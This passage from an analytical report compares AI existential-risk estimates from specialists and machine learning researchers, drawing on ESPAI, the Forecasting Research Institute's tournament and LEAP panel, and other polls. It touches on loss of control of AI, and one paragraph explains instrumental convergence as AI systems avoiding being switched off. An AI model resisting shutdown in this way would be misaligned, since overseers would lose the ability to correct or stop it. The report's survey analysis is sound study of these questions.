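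None of these polls followed the same people over several years, so a change in the estimates could reflect either changed minds or a different sample. The 2022 tournament recorded repeated forecasts from the same participants, but only for about four months. Clarke's team covered a longer period by asking respondents to recall their earlier views. Of those who answered in 2020, 69% said they had lowered their estimate for the hostile-superintelligence scenario since their first year in the field. But they were relying on memory, and they may have moved the probability to other scenarios rather than lowered their overall estimate.

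## Did the two groups' estimates move together?

Showing that the two groups' estimates moved together requires at least an earlier and a later estimate from each group, covering about the same period and answering comparable questions. ESPAI provides both estimates for machine learning researchers, but no poll of existential-risk specialists repeated an earlier poll's question. The best substitute is to pair each specialist poll with the ESPAI question closest to it in wording and date.

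### The closest pairs

| Specialists: median, mean | Machine learning researchers: median, mean | Mismatches |
|---|---|---|
| Clarke's team, August 2020. Existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time: 10%, 23% | ESPAI, summer 2022. Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances, at any time: 5%, 15.7% | Definitions differ somewhat; nearly two years apart |
| Bensinger, May 2021. Future drastically worse because AI systems do not do what deployers intended, at any time: 30%, about 40% | ESPAI, summer 2022. Extinction or disempowerment through inability to control AI, at any time: 10%, 20.5% | Specialists' event is broader; about a year apart |
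| Summit attendees, February 2026. Extinction or disempowerment from any cause before 2100: 25%, 34% | ESPAI, October 2023. Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances within 100 years: 5%, 14.4% | Any cause against AI alone; deadlines of 2100 and 2123; over two years apart |

Both groups' medians are five points lower in the summit row than in the Bensinger row, but the researchers' drop comes entirely from switching questions. ESPAI included both questions in October 2023, and the median was 10% for loss of control and 5% for the 100-year version. The specialists' drop could easily have the same cause, since their question changed even more.

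The gap between the groups is 20 points in both of those rows and about 20 points on the means. This is probably a coincidence, because the questions were mismatched in such different ways. Bensinger's question covered a broader kind of outcome, and the summit's covered causes other than AI.

A 2026 panel gives a rough idea of how much those other causes might add. As *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert attributed about two thirds of that risk this century to AI if AI advances rapidly, and roughly 30% if it advances slowly. If the summit attendees divided their 25% the same way, AI would account for about 8 to 17 points of it. Most of them expected rapid progress, so the higher figure is the better guess, and it is more than three times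 the researchers' 5%. The earlier deadline should have lowered the attendees' answers slightly. Nobody knows how machine learning researchers would have answered in February 2026, after two more years of progress.

The gap was much smaller in the 2020 survey, at five points on the median and about seven on the mean. The events being compared are also more alike than those in Bensinger's survey and ESPAI. By contrast, Conjecture's staff gave a median 60 points above the researchers' on almost the same loss-of-control question, but these respondents all worked for one company.

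Specialists gave the higher estimate in every pair, by 5 to 60 points. These pairs are decent evidence that a gap exists, but they can't show whether it widened, because the choice of poll changes the size of the gap far more than a few years of changing opinion plausibly could.

### What changed among machine learning researchers

ESPAI's own data are more reliable and show one clear fall. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability respondents gave to an "extremely bad" outcome dropped by about a third, and the share who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%.

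The venues that AI Impacts added in 2023 probably don't explain the whole drop from 48% to 38% in the share of respondents who answered 10% or more. Authors from the two original conferences made up 58% of the sample. If 48% of them had still answered 10% or more, only about 24% of everyone else could have done so. Grace and colleagues compared those authors with the full sample and would very likely have noticed a difference that large.

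The average probability respondents gave to an extremely *good* outcome also fell slightly, so answers shifted from both ends towards the middle rather than simply becoming more optimistic. Answers about extinction or disempowerment barely changed. The trend to compare with the specialists' could therefore be a fall or almost no change, depending on which question from the same two surveys is used.

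The unchanging median is little help, given how many people round to 5%. Suppose nine researchers answer a survey twice:

| | Answers, in % | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 10, 10, 25 | 5% | 7% |
| Second survey | 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 | 5% | 13% |

In this invented example, five of the nine people have raised their estimates, one of them from 10% to 30%, and nobody has lowered theirs. The mean has almost doubled, but the median is still 5%. The median can therefore stay the same through a change this large, though real opinion may not have shifted this much.

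Researchers seem to have become more concerned between 2016 and 2022, even though their median estimate didn't move. The share who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% to 68%, and it was 70% in 2023. Respondents also came to see one safety problem as more important and harder to solve, which ESPAI describes by quoting the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". But people can come to want more safety research without thinking disaster any more likely, for example if they gradually decide that a 5% risk is too high.

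Researchers' forecasts of when HLMI would arrive changed far more abruptly. The combined forecast for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in the 2022 survey, and 2047 in the survey fourteen months later.

The way ESPAI asks about dates doesn't explain this thirteen-year shift. Half the respondents name a year for a given probability, and the other half give a probability for a given year, which always produces later forecasts. In 2023 the two formats put HLMI 17 and 34 years away respectively, both closer than the combined forecast of 37 years in 2022. However, the change was concentrated in the most ambitious milestones. Across 32 narrower tasks in both surveys, such as folding laundry or writing a simple program, the expected date moved only one year closer on average, and for 11 of the tasks it moved further away.

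The forecast date for HLMI moved thirteen years earlier, but the estimated risk did not rise. These results are compatible because respondents answer the "extremely bad" question on the assumption that HLMI will exist, and the version about AI advances in general has no deadline. An earlier date raises the answer to either question only if the respondent thinks a faster arrival is more dangerous, for example because it leaves less time to prepare. Answers to the 100-year version would depend more on the date, but there is no earlier result for comparison.

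AI Impacts has released results from the 2024 wave. The title, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, suggests that expected dates moved closer again. It doesn't show whether the estimated risk rose, so we know the median stayed at 5% only up to 2023.

### When several groups answer the same question

Comparing matched polls always leaves some doubt about whether differences in wording affected the answers. A few projects avoided this problem by asking several kinds of expert the same question. This measures the gap between the groups better, but detecting movement still requires asking the question again later.

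Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe the earliest survey, from 2012–13, in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. Respondents overall saw about a one-in-three chance that machines able to do most human jobs would be "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. The philosophers of AI and others in speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe at nearly three times the technical researchers' estimate, so a gap of this kind existed well before large language models, and before most of today's AI safety organisations.

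In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the gap between AI experts and existential-risk specialists was much smaller. Experts on existential risk in general gave a median of 4.75% for AI causing human extinction by 2100, and AI experts gave 3%. The general group had only 15 people, and Grace and colleagues report wide margins of error for both medians (1.9% to 14% for the general experts and 0.5% to 10% for the AI experts), so the two groups may not have differed at all. Some of the AI experts also worked on existential risk, so the tournament did not cleanly compare specialists with the kind of researcher who answers ESPAI. It is still the nearest thing to a direct comparison on literal extinction, and its results do not support a fivefold gap.

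The tournament's larger disagreement was with the superforecasters, people whose forecasts in past tournaments had been unusually accurate. The 88 who took part gave a median of 0.38%, about an eighth of the AI experts' figure. Despite the rewards for careful forecasting, four months of argument did little to bring the two sides' estimates closer. If people with incentives to listen barely changed their estimates, two professional communities that mostly read different papers are unlikely to influence each other's. A common cause, such as a startling new AI system, would be a likelier explanation than persuasion if their estimates ever moved together.

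The Forecasting Research Institute brought the record up to 2026 with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public in waves. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, panel members estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. They did so for two imagined futures. In the slow one, AI is merely a capable assistant to human workers; in the rapid one, by 2030 it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert's answers were:

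| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These estimates are for a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, not for extinction. The 2022 tournament included almost the same event, and the AI experts' median then was 12% by 2100. If experts think faster progress is riskier, their overall estimates should be no higher than their estimates for the rapid future, so the overall LEAP median would probably be 10% or less. Four years of very fast AI progress therefore don't seem to have raised experts' estimates for this event, though this is only weak evidence because the two panels had different members. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives one figure for all experts, so we can't tell from it whether specialists and other AI researchers diverged over that period.

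LEAP also suggests that superforecasters take AI seriously. They gave a 70% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, compared with 62% from the experts and 35% from the public. Their disagreement with the AI experts in 2022 was about how likely such harm is to escalate to human extinction.

### Why specialists might give higher estimates

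People who already fear AI may be more likely to make a career of reducing its risks. An audience at Harvard shows how strongly interest in the subject can select for high estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience answered a question adapted from ESPAI before the event began, so the speakers can't have influenced the answers. The median was in the 40–60% range and the mean was 50.5%. Differences in the question may have contributed, because the organisers offered ranges instead of a blank box and added the qualification "unimpeded". The event also took place after more than two further years of AI progress. But these differences probably don't explain most of the tenfold gap between the audience's median and ESPAI's.

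The audience may have read about AI risk beforehand, so their answers don't show whether worry or reading came first. The same ambiguity applies to ESPAI, where respondents who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave a higher median estimate. To tell which came first, a survey would have to question people before they entered the field and again afterwards. The nearest substitute is the 2020 poll in which most specialists remembered lowering their estimate for a hostile superintelligence after their first year. If their memories are right, they were already worried about at least that scenario when they entered the field.

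Many specialists prefer a different explanation, which is that they know arguments other researchers have never encountered. In a 2025 survey of AI experts, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding being switched off. The least concerned participants were also the least familiar with ideas like this. This fits the explanation well, but the lack of concern could equally have come first, because people who find a danger implausible have little reason to learn the terms used to discuss it.

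ESPAI offers a partial test, because some of its questions summarise an argument before asking for an opinion. One argument is that once AI does nearly all research and development, it will speed up its own improvement and make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent in both 2022 and 2023 thought this had about an even chance of being broadly correct. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, write that many leading AI researchers, not only specialists, expect AI to transform the world more than any earlier technological revolution, for much the same reason. After reading Russell's argument, 54% of ESPAI respondents in 2023 called the problem it describes very important or among the most important in the field.

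Machine learning researchers can evidently take several of the main arguments seriously and still put the chance of extinction at 5%. Reading a short summary is not the same as studying the subject for years, and a specialist could reply that the step from "AI improves itself" to "humanity loses control" is still missing. But in 2023, 55% of the ESPAI respondents who were asked said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due to misunderstandings of AI research "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Grace and colleagues suggest that these respondents may have been thinking of the general public, so the result doesn't necessarily reflect their view of specialists.

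The two groups also expect advanced AI at different times. The median summit attendee in 2026 gave a 50% chance that artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, would arrive by 2033. ESPAI's 2023 forecast was 2047 for AI that can do all tasks and 2116 for AI that can automate all occupations. If researchers' forecasts have kept getting earlier since 2023, some of the difference will have disappeared.

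Later dates for advanced AI can't explain the gap simply by leaving less time for a disaster. A researcher who agreed with the summit's median, that advanced AI would bring a 25% chance of catastrophe, would reach 5% within 100 years only if they saw a one-in-five chance of advanced AI appearing in that time. ESPAI respondents collectively gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. They also gave a median of 5% for an "extremely bad" outcome when told to assume that HLMI will exist.

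Speed could still matter in another way, because LEAP's experts put the risk by 2100 five times as high for rapid progress as for slow progress. In their written reasons, both optimists and pessimists said that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt. If every specialist expected rapid progress and every machine learning researcher expected slow progress, that alone could produce a ratio as large as 25% to 5%, but the real differences in expectations are smaller. ESPAI respondents' risk estimates also did not change when their forecast for HLMI moved thirteen years earlier. Expected dates therefore probably explain only part of the gap.

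The last explanation is that people in a small field may drift towards their colleagues' numbers, or keep quiet about numbers that would make them look foolish. This is plausible for both groups, and critics of the 2026 summit made the charge directly, but there is very little evidence about it. Strong pressure to conform should make answers cluster together, but the answers to both the summit poll and Bensinger's were widely spread. Grace and colleagues also report that when ESPAI asked machine learning researchers how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, 46% answered "a moderate amount" and 10% "a lot". A wide spread doesn't rule out social pressure that shifts answers in the same direction, though. Measuring that would require comparing the estimates people write down privately before a meeting with those they give after hearing everyone else's.
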